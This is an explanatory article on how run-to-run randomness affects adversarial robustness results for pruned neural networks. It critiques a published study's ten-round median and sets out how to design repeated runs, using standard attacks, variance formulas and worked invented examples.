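# Reporting run-to-run variation in adversarial robustness experiments on pruned networks

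## Robustness tests on pruned networks and why a single run can mislead

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by removing some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or whole units. The smaller network needs less memory and computation, which suits phones, vehicles and other hardware with tight limits. Many of those uses also require a network that resists tampering with its inputs, and since about 2018 researchers have been measuring how pruning affects that resistance. Repeating the whole experiment changes the result, so some researchers run it several times and report a summary. Meng and colleagues, for example, report the median of ten rounds in a pruning study.

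### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021) lists the three usual ways to measure the change to an image. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Most work on pruned networks uses L∞. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

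Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. For n test inputs x with correct labels y, a classifier C and an attack A:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(A,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(A(x_i))=y_i\,\big],\qquad \|A(x_i)-x_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is still right and 0 when it is wrong. Without an attack, the formula gives ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy in the literature. A robust accuracy means very little without its attack and budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (Luyu Wang, Gavin Weiguang Ding and colleagues, 2018) reports that one unpruned network had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at a budget of 0.1, 13.6% at 0.3, and 0.3% under a stronger attack with the budget still at 0.3.

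A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction. Counting only the inputs that the network also classifies correctly gives a lower bound. The two bounds can be far apart. Merkle and colleagues remark that certified robustness is only a fraction of the measured robustness that networks gain from adversarial training, the common defence in which developers include adversarial examples in the training data.

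### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the error worse, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of the same kind, typically tens of them, and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. It usually starts at a random point within the budget, so two PGD attacks on the same network can end in different places. Some authors, including Merkle and colleagues, describe a version that starts from the unaltered image.

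AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and differ in the loss they use. *Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of pruning methods designed to preserve robustness, compared published PGD results with its own AutoAttack results for the same methods. The AutoAttack figures were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points lower, and the paper concludes that earlier papers had often overestimated robustness. However, the benchmark also used newly pruned networks, and for some methods the sparsities did not quite match, so the stronger attack may not account for the whole gap.

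### How pruning works

Researchers usually start by training a dense (unpruned) network. They then remove the weights that are unimportant by some criterion, most simply those closest to zero, and train the remaining network further to recover lost accuracy, which is called fine-tuning. Doing this once is one-shot pruning. In iterative pruning, they repeat the removal and fine-tuning until they reach the desired sparsity, which is the share of weights or units removed.

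Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. It leaves large matrices full of zeros, which save little time on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole filters or units, which makes the network itself smaller. But at 90% sparsity, nearly all the methods in the benchmark by Piras and colleagues kept more accuracy and robustness when used to prune individual weights.

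Unlike the usual procedure, data-free pruning uses the trained network to choose what to remove, without the training data, and involves no fine-tuning afterwards. The study by Meng and colleagues uses this approach. Skipping fine-tuning eliminates the random choices it involves, although a data-free method may still pick units partly at random.

### One run is one draw

Training starts from random weights and takes the training examples in random order. Fine-tuning shuffles them again, and PGD may start from a random point. A random number generator produces all these choices, and its starting number, the seed, determines them. A run is one repetition of the experiment with fresh random choices, and its result is one draw from the distribution of results the same procedure could give. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce that result but doesn't make it typical.

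A table in the paper by Merkle and colleagues happens to show how a single run can mislead. It lists clean accuracy for nine pruning methods at several compression rates, starting with no compression. At that point the methods have not yet done anything, so the nine networks should be equivalent, but their accuracies range from 84.4% to 86.3%.

Two quantities describe such scatter, the standard deviation and the standard error. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single run from the mean. In an invented example, five runs of one experiment give robust accuracies of 46, 49, 49, 53 and 53%, with a mean of 50%. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 1, 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 36. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 9, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The standard error is the uncertainty of the mean itself, calculated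 as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here it is 3/√5, or about 1.3 points. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same, because single runs still vary as much as before.

Suppose a dense network and a pruned one share this distribution, so that pruning has no effect. An author who runs each once might get 46 for the dense network and 53 for the pruned one, and would report that pruning improved robustness by seven points. If the two results were swapped, the same author would warn against pruning.

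### Opposite findings in 2018

Early studies of how pruning affects robustness disagreed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, noted that two concurrent studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, "surprisingly draw opposite conclusions" about the effect of pruning. The first is the paper by Luyu Wang and colleagues quoted above. The second was a workshop submission that became a conference paper with a different first author, *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation* (Siyue Wang, Xiao Wang and colleagues, 2018). Both teams trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and pruned them without losing clean accuracy.

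| | Luyu Wang and colleagues | Siyue Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | one shot, then fine-tuning | 20 rounds of pruning and retraining |
| Weights removed | 98% | about 86% (network seven times smaller) |
| Attack and budget | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.25 |
| Dense network | 70.3% still correct | attack succeeds on 45.6% |
| Pruned network | 47.1% still correct | attack succeeds on 20.2% |
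| Verdict | pruning hurts | pruning helps |

Neither paper reports repeated runs or any measure of spread, so the published figures don't show how much of either effect is chance. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain two gaps of more than twenty points each, and there are many other possible explanations. The teams used different architectures, pruning schedules, sparsities and perturbation budgets. Even their dense networks differed widely in robustness. At a budget of 0.1, FGSM left the first team's network correct on 70.3% of images, while it succeeded against the second team's only 9.0% of the time.

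The small effects in the same papers could more easily be due to chance. Luyu Wang and colleagues report that their pruned networks were more vulnerable to a black-box attack, which needs only the network's predictions. But with 98% of the weights removed, accuracy under the attack fell only from 59.6% to 59.2%, or four images in a thousand. In an appendix, they report that mild pruning made an adversarially trained network slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After filter pruning removed half the parameters, accuracy under PGD rose from 47.1% to 47.8%. Retraining the same dense network with another seed might change the accuracy by that much.

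Guo and colleagues were more careful to repeat their experiments. For each architecture they trained ten dense networks from different random starting weights and pruned all ten step by step. Moderate sparsity made the networks more robust, but past some threshold robustness fell, sometimes before clean accuracy did. The earlier team that found harm had removed far more of its network, which fits this pattern but doesn't fully explain why the two earlier papers disagree. Guo and colleagues also tested a ready-made network with 98% of its weights removed. It did better than its dense counterpart under FGSM, 38.2% against 26.6%, but worse under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The average change needed fell from 1.39 to 1.11. So a single pair of networks can support either conclusion, depending on the attack.

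In the NeurIPS reviews of *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), a reviewer who leaned towards rejection complained that the authors had mentioned the conflicting papers without explaining the difference.

### Where the question stands

Five years later the evidence was still mixed. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the experiments and found more evidence for the positive results, but noted that the positive studies had not used PGD, which made comparison difficult. They also stress that those studies had retrained their networks after pruning, but retraining can't explain the disagreement, because Luyu Wang's team also fine-tuned and still found harm.

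Recent theory has not settled the matter either. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) write that a comprehensive understanding "is still lacking" and that, on the less favourable reading of the literature, the effect depends heavily on the attack and on the degree and type of compression. They also explain how compressibility can reduce robustness. When a few units carry most of a layer's weight, the rest are easy to prune, but the network becomes very sensitive along a few directions, so an attacker can produce a large effect with a small change in those directions. In their experiments, the vulnerability persisted under adversarial training.

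*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for reinforcement learning, where a system learns a task by trial and reward. It proves that pruning alone steadily improves certified robustness. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this kind of certificate concerns how much the output can change, and a network with every weight removed would ignore its input, so disturbing the input could not change its output. In the paper's tests on a simulated hopping robot, robustness rose until about 40% pruning, after which the loss of ordinary performance outweighed the gain.

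Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, still call the findings contradictory. They suspect that the results differ because of whether single weights or structures are pruned, when they are pruned, by what criterion, and whether the training was adversarial. They extended the set-up of Luyu Wang's team to adversarially trained networks, made five runs per setting, and found that pruning had little effect. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 averaged 91.2% with no pruning, 92.3% at 60% sparsity and 89.6% at 80%. The standard deviations were about one point, and reporting them makes the differences between sparsity levels look much less like real effects of pruning.

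The larger benchmark by Piras and colleagues reports single values without error bars for HYDRA, a pruning method that learns which weights matter for robustness. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 42.8% for one dense architecture, 43.8% after removing 90% of its weights and 35.6% after removing 99%. The seven-point loss is probably real, but the one-point gain could easily vanish or change sign if someone trained and pruned the network again.

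## The ten-round median in a published pruning study

Companies that receive a trained network from someone else often can't get the training data, so they need a way to prune the network without it. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose such a method in *Supervised Robustness-preserving Data-free Neural Network Pruning*. It removes units a few at a time, partly at random, and is designed to keep the network robust as it shrinks. In their main experiment, they ran ten rounds on four networks and plotted the median.

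### What the authors measured

They trained one network for each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Network | Parameters | Robustness tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | detecting fraud | 4 layers, fully connected | 6,145 | no |
| KDD Cup'99 | detecting network intrusions | 6 layers, fully connected | 245,655 | no |
| MNIST | recognising digits | 5 layers, fully connected | 125,898 | yes |
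| CIFAR-10 | recognising objects in photographs | 13 layers, 3 of them fully connected | 753,866 | yes |

The method prunes only fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. For the CIFAR-10 network, "80% pruned" therefore means that the method removes 80% of the hidden units in those layers and leaves the convolutional layers, which hold most of the network's units, intact.

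The authors pruned each network in steps until they had removed 80% of these hidden units, and took measurements after every step. They measured robustness with FGSM at L∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, both smaller than those in the two conflicting MNIST studies of 2018.

Their measure of robustness differs a little from robust accuracy. For a pruned network g, they count the test inputs x that g classifies correctly both before and after the attack:

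$$Z=\big|\{x : g(x_{\text{adv}})=g(x)=y\}\big|$$

They then compare this count with the unpruned network's count. So a network that preserves 50% of its robustness gets half as many inputs right under attack as it did before pruning. If the original got 8,000 images right, the pruned one gets 4,000 right.

The fraud network lost almost nothing, even at 80% sparsity. All four networks kept half of their original accuracy with half of their units removed, and the two image networks kept at least half of their robustness at 70% sparsity. The authors also compared their method with one-shot pruning, which removes the most replaceable units without checking the effect on the output. The largest relative gains on the image networks were 42% in robustness, on MNIST, and 66% in accuracy, on CIFAR-10. These gains are for the most favourable sparsity level, and the authors don't state whether this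 comparison also uses ten rounds.

### How the method chooses units

When the method removes a unit, it first finds a similar unit in the same layer and adds the removed unit's outgoing weights to that unit's own. The next layer then receives roughly the same signal as before. The choice of units proceeds layer by layer:

1. The algorithm scores every pair of units by how easily one could replace the other, and sorts the pairs with the most replaceable first.
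2. It takes a fixed number of pairs from the top of the list. For each one it estimates how far the removal would shift the network's outputs, on top of the shifts from earlier removals. The estimate uses only the upper and lower limits of the input values, so it needs no data.
3. It turns the estimate into a single score, the energy, where lower is better.
4. It compares this energy with that of the last pair it accepted. If the new energy is no higher, the removal goes ahead. If it is higher, a random draw decides.

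The energy combines two quantities:

$$E=0.75\,\sigma(\text{NORM})+0.25\,\sigma(\text{ENT})$$

NORM is the total size of the estimated shift across all outputs. ENT is an entropy that the authors use to measure how unevenly the shift is spread across them. They reason that a small, even shift is less likely to change the prediction, even for an input that an attacker has altered. The function σ maps each quantity into a fixed range so that neither dominates the other.

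### Where chance enters

The random draw in the fourth step comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse option in order to avoid getting stuck with a poor solution. If E is the energy of the last accepted pair and E′ that of the new one, the algorithm accepts the new pair with probability

$$P=\min\!\left(1,\ e^{-(E'-E)/T}\right)$$

T is called the temperature. Here it is the share of the pruning task still to do, so it starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the network nears its target size. Early on, the algorithm lets most bad candidates through, and towards the end it turns more of them down. The table follows a candidate that would raise the energy by 0.1, with a target of 80%:

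| Share of pruning still to do (T) | Hidden units already removed | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 76% | 0.14 |

A single draw can lead one round to accept a pair that another round rejects, which leaves the two networks with different weights. The algorithm then ranks the remaining pairs differently in each network and compares later candidates with a different energy. Two rounds that start from the same network can therefore end with quite different sets of surviving units.

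How much the draws matter depends on how much the energy rises, and σ limits the rises because it flattens out for large inputs. If σ is the standard logistic function and ENT stays the same, an increase in NORM from 1 to 2 raises the energy by 0.11, and at T = 0.2 the algorithm accepts the candidate with probability 0.57. An increase from 5 to 6 raises the energy by only 0.003, and the probability is 0.98. Meng and colleagues warn that the estimated shifts can become extremely large in networks with many layers. In such a network only the entropy term would cause many rejections, and the rounds might closely resemble one another. Meng and colleagues don't report how often their algorithm rejected a candidate, so it is hard to know how different the ten rounds were.

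### What the ten rounds seem to vary

Nothing else in the procedure appears to change between rounds. The paper describes its networks as pre-trained, lists one per dataset, and reuses "the same four models" for the comparison with one-shot pruning. FGSM has no random starting point, so it always produces the same adversarial example for the same network and image. The authors' public Python package, *PAODING-DL*, works similarly. According to its documentation, it loads a saved network from a file, prunes it and tests it with FGSM. The documentation's example uses the same budgets, 0.01 and 0.05.

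Neither the paper nor the documentation specifies what a round repeats, so it is still an inference that only the pruning choices vary between rounds. The package includes a test script that trains sample networks before pruning them, and running it ten times without fixing the seed would mean pruning ten different networks.

If the inference is right, the median curves show what the pruning method typically does to one particular MNIST network and one particular CIFAR-10 network. Training the same architecture again from another seed might produce a curve that lies above or below all ten of the original rounds, and running more rounds on the first network would not reveal this.

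Anyone who has the results of the individual rounds can compare their accuracy at 0% pruning. If every round started from the same network, all ten values must agree. Robustness as a share of the original can't be used for this check because it starts at 100% whether or not the authors retrained the network.

### No stated reason for ten or for the median

The authors give no reason for running ten rounds or for reporting the median, though they explain several of their other settings. They chose the attack budgets with reference to earlier papers, found the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 by tuning, and justify a threshold in the entropy calculation in a footnote. They may have chosen the median because one outlying round hardly moves it.

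Computing time probably didn't limit the study to ten rounds. At the slowest setting, pruning to 80% took between 30.5 seconds for the fraud network and 435.4 seconds for the MNIST network. All four networks together took about thirteen and a half minutes, so ten rounds would take about two and a quarter hours and a hundred rounds less than a day, plus the time to test the networks.

The tuning may also make the method look somewhat better than it would on a new network, because the study chose the two weights by observing how pruning affected the same networks whose results it reports. All ten rounds would share this advantage.

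### Fifteen rounds and a shaded range

An earlier preprint of the study reported its repeats more fully. It covered six networks: one for credit card fraud, one for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, and two each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a different activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output) in each pair member. It reported 15 rounds, with the median drawn as a curve and the range from the lowest round to the highest shaded. It measured robustness on all six networks, with a much larger budget of 0.5 for the fraud and X-ray networks. It gave no reason for choosing 15 rounds either.

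The main results also changed between the versions. In the preprint, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks kept at least half of their robustness at 60% pruning, and all six networks kept half of their accuracy at 70%. In the conference paper, the corresponding pruning levels were 70% for robustness and 50% for accuracy. But the authors had also replaced some of the networks, so we can learn little from these changes about the effect of running fewer rounds.

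Going from fifteen rounds to ten costs some precision. Losing the range matters more, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten rounds at 70% pruning preserve these percentages of the original robustness:

- Method A: 58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62
- Method B: 35, 42, 50, 55, 59, 61, 64, 67, 70, 72

Both medians are 60, so the two methods would look identical on a plot of medians. Yet a company that prunes its network once and installs the result can expect roughly 60 with method A, but might get 35 with method B. Users of this method do the pruning themselves, without the original training data to repair a bad outcome, so they also need to know the spread between rounds. They could prune several times and keep the best network, but only if they have labelled test data and know that the rounds differ enough to make it worthwhile.

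The published claim that the image networks preserve at least half of their robustness at 70% needs the same caution, because it is about medians. With ten rounds, a median of at least 50% guarantees only that five rounds reached that level. The other five may have fallen short by any amount.

The range would also help readers interpret one of the paper's more surprising observations. Meng and colleagues report that robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose slightly as they removed more units, and they take this as evidence that their selection criterion works. A rising median guarantees only that at least one round rose. In an extreme case, five rounds are at 60 and five at 64, so the median is 62. After the next pruning step, four of the lower rounds fall to 55 and the fifth rises to 65, while the upper five fall to 63. The median is now 63, although nine of the ten networks became less robust.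 Real results are unlikely to be this extreme, but when the rise is slight, readers need some way to rule out such aoutcome. The shaded range would provide partial evidence, but a count of the rounds that rose would be enough to settle the question.

### A curve that no single round followed

The usual way to draw a median curve is to take all the rounds at one sparsity level, find their median, and then do the same at the next level. The authors don't describe their procedure, but this is the natural reading of it. The median at 40% may then come from a different round than the median at 60%. An invented example with three rounds shows what can happen. The figures are percentages of the original robustness:

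| | 20% pruned | 40% pruned | 60% pruned | 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round A | 90 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Round B | 80 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Round C | 70 | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| Median | 80 | 70 | 55 | 35 |

The median declines gradually, by 10, 15 and 20 points, but each of the three networks dropped sharply at some point. Round A lost 30 points between 20% and 40%, round B lost 35 points in the next interval, and round C lost 45 points in the last. Because these drops happened in different intervals, the median value came from different rounds along the curve, and none of the sharp drops appeared in it.

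The paper also concludes that the method does not show "any drastic performance decay" as pruning proceeds. That may well be correct, but a smooth median curve is weak evidence for it. Adding the shaded range wouldn't settle the question, because the range also treats each sparsity level separately. In the example, it runs from 70 to 90 at the first level and from 20 to 50 at the last, which would fit three steady declines just as well. A reader would need to see each round as a thin line, or the largest drop within each round.

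Ten values have no middle one, so their median is normally the average of the fifth and sixth in ranked order. The point plotted at a given sparsity level may then be a value that none of the ten networks had. The preprint's median over fifteen rounds is the eighth value, which always comes from an actual round.

Medians at each level also require a result from every round at that level. According to the method description, every step removes a fixed share of the units. But the printed algorithm doesn't replace a rejected pair within the same step, so a round with many rejections would shrink its network more slowly. If that happened, the medians must have either matched rounds by sparsity instead of by step or combined networks of slightly different sizes. The paper doesn't specify which.

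### The later toolkit paper

The group later turned the method into a general tool that also prunes convolutional layers. In *PAODING*, Meng, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested it on four networks, removing 5% of the units at a time up to 50%. They again measured robustness to FGSM only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both networks stayed almost as robust until 20% of their units were gone, and at 50% they kept half their original robustness. The paper mentions no repeated runs, so its curves may come from a single round.

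| | Preprint | Conference paper | Toolkit paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Networks tested for robustness | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest share of units removed | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Rounds | 15 | 10 | not stated |
| Summary | median | median | not stated |
| Spread | full range | not shown | not shown |

The toolkit paper is very short, so lack of space may explain part of this. Repeats may also have been less necessary. For convolutional layers, the tool ranks the channels (groups of filter weights) by the size of their weights and removes the smallest, which involves no chance. For fully connected layers, the toolkit paper reports adopting the approach of the 2023 paper, but it describes only the two quantities that make up the energy and doesn't mention simulated annealing. If the researchers dropped the random draw, ten rounds of pruning the same network would produce ten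 identical curves. If they kept it, each curve is one sample from a distribution whose width they had plotted in the preprint.

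## Deciding what should change from one run to the next

Ten runs of an experiment may repeat every step, from setting the random initial weights to the final attack, or only the last few. The right choice depends on the claim the result should support, so the experimenter has to settle the claim first.

### Three kinds of claim

The narrowest claim concerns one finished network. A company that has already pruned a network for its product wants to know how well those weights withstand an attack, so results from other seeds don't matter to it. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when people compare models they didn't train, the test data is the only source of variation left. In a robustness test, an attack with random starting points adds a second source.

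A broader claim is about a pruning procedure applied to one trained network, for example that removing 70% of this network's units usually preserves at least half of its robustness. Each run then starts from the same dense network and repeats the pruning and any fine-tuning with new random choices. Meng and colleagues seem to have run their ten rounds this way.

Researchers who propose a pruning method usually want to claim that it preserves robustness in general. To support that claim, they need to train a separate dense network from new initial weights for each run, because readers will apply the method to their own networks.

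Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, similarly distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most researchers download the language model BERT instead of training it, so a large literature is based on a few sets of weights. To let others test whether a finding holds for the procedure, they trained 25 new copies of BERT with different initial weights and data order. They suggest using such a collection to test, for example, whether pruning a model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, makes it perform worse.

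Treating a difference between two trained networks as a difference between the methods that produced them leads to false findings, as Reimers and Gurevych (2018) demonstrated in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. On each of seven language tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times, changing only the random numbers, and divided the results into two groups as though they came from rival methods. They then compared pairs across the groups with a standard significance test, which should give a false alarm in at most 5% of cases. Depending on the task, 10.7% to 34.5% of the pairs differed significantly. The test worked correctly, since the two networks in such a pair probably did differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that one method was better, because both were the same.

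The table shows what each claim requires.

| Random source | One finished network | Pruning one trained network | Method in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | keep | keep | re-draw |
| Data order and augmentation in training | keep | keep | re-draw |
| Choice of pruned units | keep | re-draw | re-draw |
| Fine-tuning | keep | re-draw | re-draw |
| Attack starting points | try several, keep the worst result | try several, keep the worst result | try several, keep the worst result |
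| Test inputs | keep | keep | keep, or re-draw with the training data |
| Hardware effects | negligible once training is over | vary by themselves in fine-tuning | vary by themselves in training |

In *Sources of Variation*, a short guide for biologists, Altman and Krzywinski (2015) note that general statements hold only across the factors that the experimenter varied. Running ten new seeds for one architecture on CIFAR-10 therefore supports claims only about that architecture on that dataset.

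### Training the dense network

The experimenter re-draws the initial weights by changing the seed before the program creates the network. The safest way to keep the weights fixed is to save them to a file and load that file in every run.

Besides shuffling the examples, training programs usually augment them, for instance by randomly cropping or flipping images. Adversarial training also uses random starting points for its attacks. These steps may use different random number generators, and setting one seed doesn't always control all of them. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, describes a case where the seed controlled the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all three runs in each group saw the training examples in the same order. The paper calls the reported standard deviations a lower bound on the full variation. That is reasonable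 for the true spread, but an estimate from three runs is so rough that it could also be too high. A simple precaution is to print the first few training examples under two different seeds and check that they differ.

Steady clean accuracy doesn't prove that seeds don't matter. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an experiment that combined three data orders with five model seeds. Neither data order nor model seed affected accuracy on data like the training data, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar data by similar amounts. Adversarial examples are a different kind of unfamiliar input, so the result may not apply to them exactly. Still, it is a good reason to measure the spread of robust accuracy directly instead of inferring it from clean accuracy.

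### Pruning and fine-tuning

Some pruning methods involve no randomness. For example, a method that removes the weights closest to zero always removes the same weights from a given dense network. The method of Meng and colleagues, however, makes its own random draws, which change with the seed.

A method's results can also depend on chance when none of its steps are random. In *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026) pass a set of example inputs through the trained network and rank its connections by their importance for those inputs. A different set could produce a different ranking. Experimenters who use such a method should therefore draw a new set for each run, unless they intend their claim to cover only one set.

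*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives every weight an importance score, adjusts the scores by training on adversarial examples, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. This process is only partly random, because the order of the training examples is random but the starting scores are proportional to the trained weights. Setting the starting scores this way also improved the results. At 99% sparsity, one network had a robust accuracy of 41.7%, compared with 36.4% to 36.8% with four kinds of random starting scores.

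Fine-tuning after pruning brings back most of the random choices of ordinary training. If the method removes the smallest weights, two prunings of the same network differ only because of fine-tuning. A script that resets the seed to the same value before each fine-tuning removes this variation too, except for hardware effects, and reports ten nearly identical results as if they were ten separate runs.

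### Attack starting points: restarts are not runs

PGD can succeed from one random starting point and fail from another, so evaluators attack each input from several starting points. Each attempt is called a restart, and an input counts as robust only if every restart fails.

Averaging over restarts can give a much higher robust accuracy than counting an image as robust only if it survives every restart. Suppose an attack from a random starting point has a 20% chance of fooling the network on an image. Averaged over many restarts, the image counts as 80% robust, but its chance of surviving ten independent restarts is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Robust accuracy is meant to measure how many inputs the network classifies correctly under every permitted change, so the 11% figure is closer to what the evaluator wants to know.

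Repeats of the experiment show how results vary between networks. Ten restarts of the attack on one network count as a single run. The experimenter summarises the runs with a mean or median and a measure of spread. Keeping only the worst of ten networks would answer a different question from the usual one, and keeping only the best would be misleading.

Sehwag and colleagues checked whether their standard test, PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, used enough restarts. Raising the restarts to 100 lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for a VGG-16, a common image network, with 95% of its weights removed, and by 0.7 points for the dense network. If both drops start from the paper's main results, 48.7% for the pruned network and 51.9% for the dense one, the gap between them changes only from 3.2 to 3.1 points, so the extra restarts had little effect on the comparison.

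The extra restarts would have distorted the comparison if only one of the networks had received them. Adding restarts to an existing set can only lower robust accuracy or leave it the same, so both sides of a comparison need the same number. The check also doesn't show how much the 3.2-point gap would change with a newly trained pair of networks. The paper gives margins of error for the clean accuracy of networks trained without adversarial examples, but only single values for robust accuracy.

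### Test inputs and hardware

Most robustness studies use the same test set in every run, which is sensible because differences between runs then come from the networks. However, the test images are a sample, and the resulting sampling error is common to all runs, so it doesn't show up in the spread between them. An experimenter who can attack only some of the images should pick them at random once and use them for every network.

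Bouthillier and colleagues go further and recommend re-drawing the data for each run. They build a new training set by sampling with replacement from all the available examples, and test on examples left out of the sample. The result then describes how the method performs on data of this kind, not just on one set of test images. In robustness work this takes a lot of compute, since each new split requires training the dense network again. The results are also hard to compare with published figures for the standard test set.

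The last source is the hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. Because the computer rounds each intermediate sum, a different order gives a slightly different total, and training can amplify the difference. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent led to substantial differences in performance. Two training runs with the same seed may therefore produce different networks.

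Researchers can suppress most of these effects. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each task on one type of hardware, fixed their software versions, and switched the GPU library to its deterministic mode. One of their five tasks still was not exactly reproducible, so they trained that network 200 times with every seed fixed to measure the remaining noise. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes training runs that ended with exactly the same weights. These runs required initial weights computed from fixed mathematical functions instead of random numbers, a fixed order for the training examples, and replacements for some GPU operations.

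Few robustness studies need to remove hardware noise. A study of a method in general can leave it in, because it would also differ for anyone repeating the work. In a study of one trained network, the important step is to save the network's weights and load them for every run, because retraining from the same seed may not reproduce the same network.

### Ten prunings of one network or one pruning of ten

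Suppose an experimenter trains *a* dense networks and prunes each of them *b* times. Two kinds of variation then affect the results. Some dense networks are more robust than others after pruning, whatever happens in the pruning itself, and σ_train is the standard deviation of these differences. Prunings of the same network also differ from one another, with a standard deviation of σ_prune, which includes any fine-tuning. If the two are independent, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the mean over all *ab* results is

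$$\text{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{a}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prune}}^2}{ab}$$

Altman and Krzywinski give the general rule behind this formula, which is to divide the variance of each source by the number of times the experiment samples it independently. There are *ab* prunings but only *a* trainings, so extra prunings of the same network can't reduce the first term.

The next table uses invented values, with σ_train at 2 percentage points of robust accuracy and σ_prune at 1 point.

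| Dense networks (a) | Prunings of each (b) | Results in total | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | √(4 + 0.1) ≈ 2.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | √(4 + 0.01) ≈ 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | √(2 + 0.5) ≈ 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | √(2 + 0.1) ≈ 1.45 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | √(0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | √(0.4 + 0.1) ≈ 0.71 |

Pruning one network ten times gives a standard error almost three times as large as pruning ten networks once each. Pruning the single network ninety more times barely reduces the standard error, and even two networks pruned once each give a smaller one than a hundred prunings of one network. All the results from a single dense network share whatever is unusual about it, so reporting the median instead of the mean wouldn't solve the problem.

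The design with one network is also misleading because its results look so consistent. Ten prunings of the same network would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the usual calculation would give a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32 points. That is correct for a claim about pruning this particular network. For a claim about the method in general, the standard error is 2.02 points, more than six times as large, which can't be estimated from the ten results alone.

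Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *Replication*, Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014) illustrate it with measurements of many cells from one mouse, which reveal little about how mice differ. *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* cites a survey of animal studies that applied a treatment at one level, such as the parents, and measured its effects at another, such as their offspring. Half of these studies contained pseudoreplication, and only 22% had genuine replication.

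The remedy in the analysis is to average the results from each dense network's prunings, then treat the *a* averages as the data. Sellam and colleagues similarly fine-tuned each of their 25 models five times and plotted one averaged result per model. Estimating σ_train and σ_prune separately requires at least two networks and at least two prunings of each. One pruning per network is enough for the standard error, because the spread of the results then includes both sources of variation.

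Computing costs can justify more than one pruning per network. If training a dense network costs c_train and pruning it once, with fine-tuning, costs c_prune, the smallest standard error for a given budget comes from choosing

$$b\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{prune}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{prune}}}}$$

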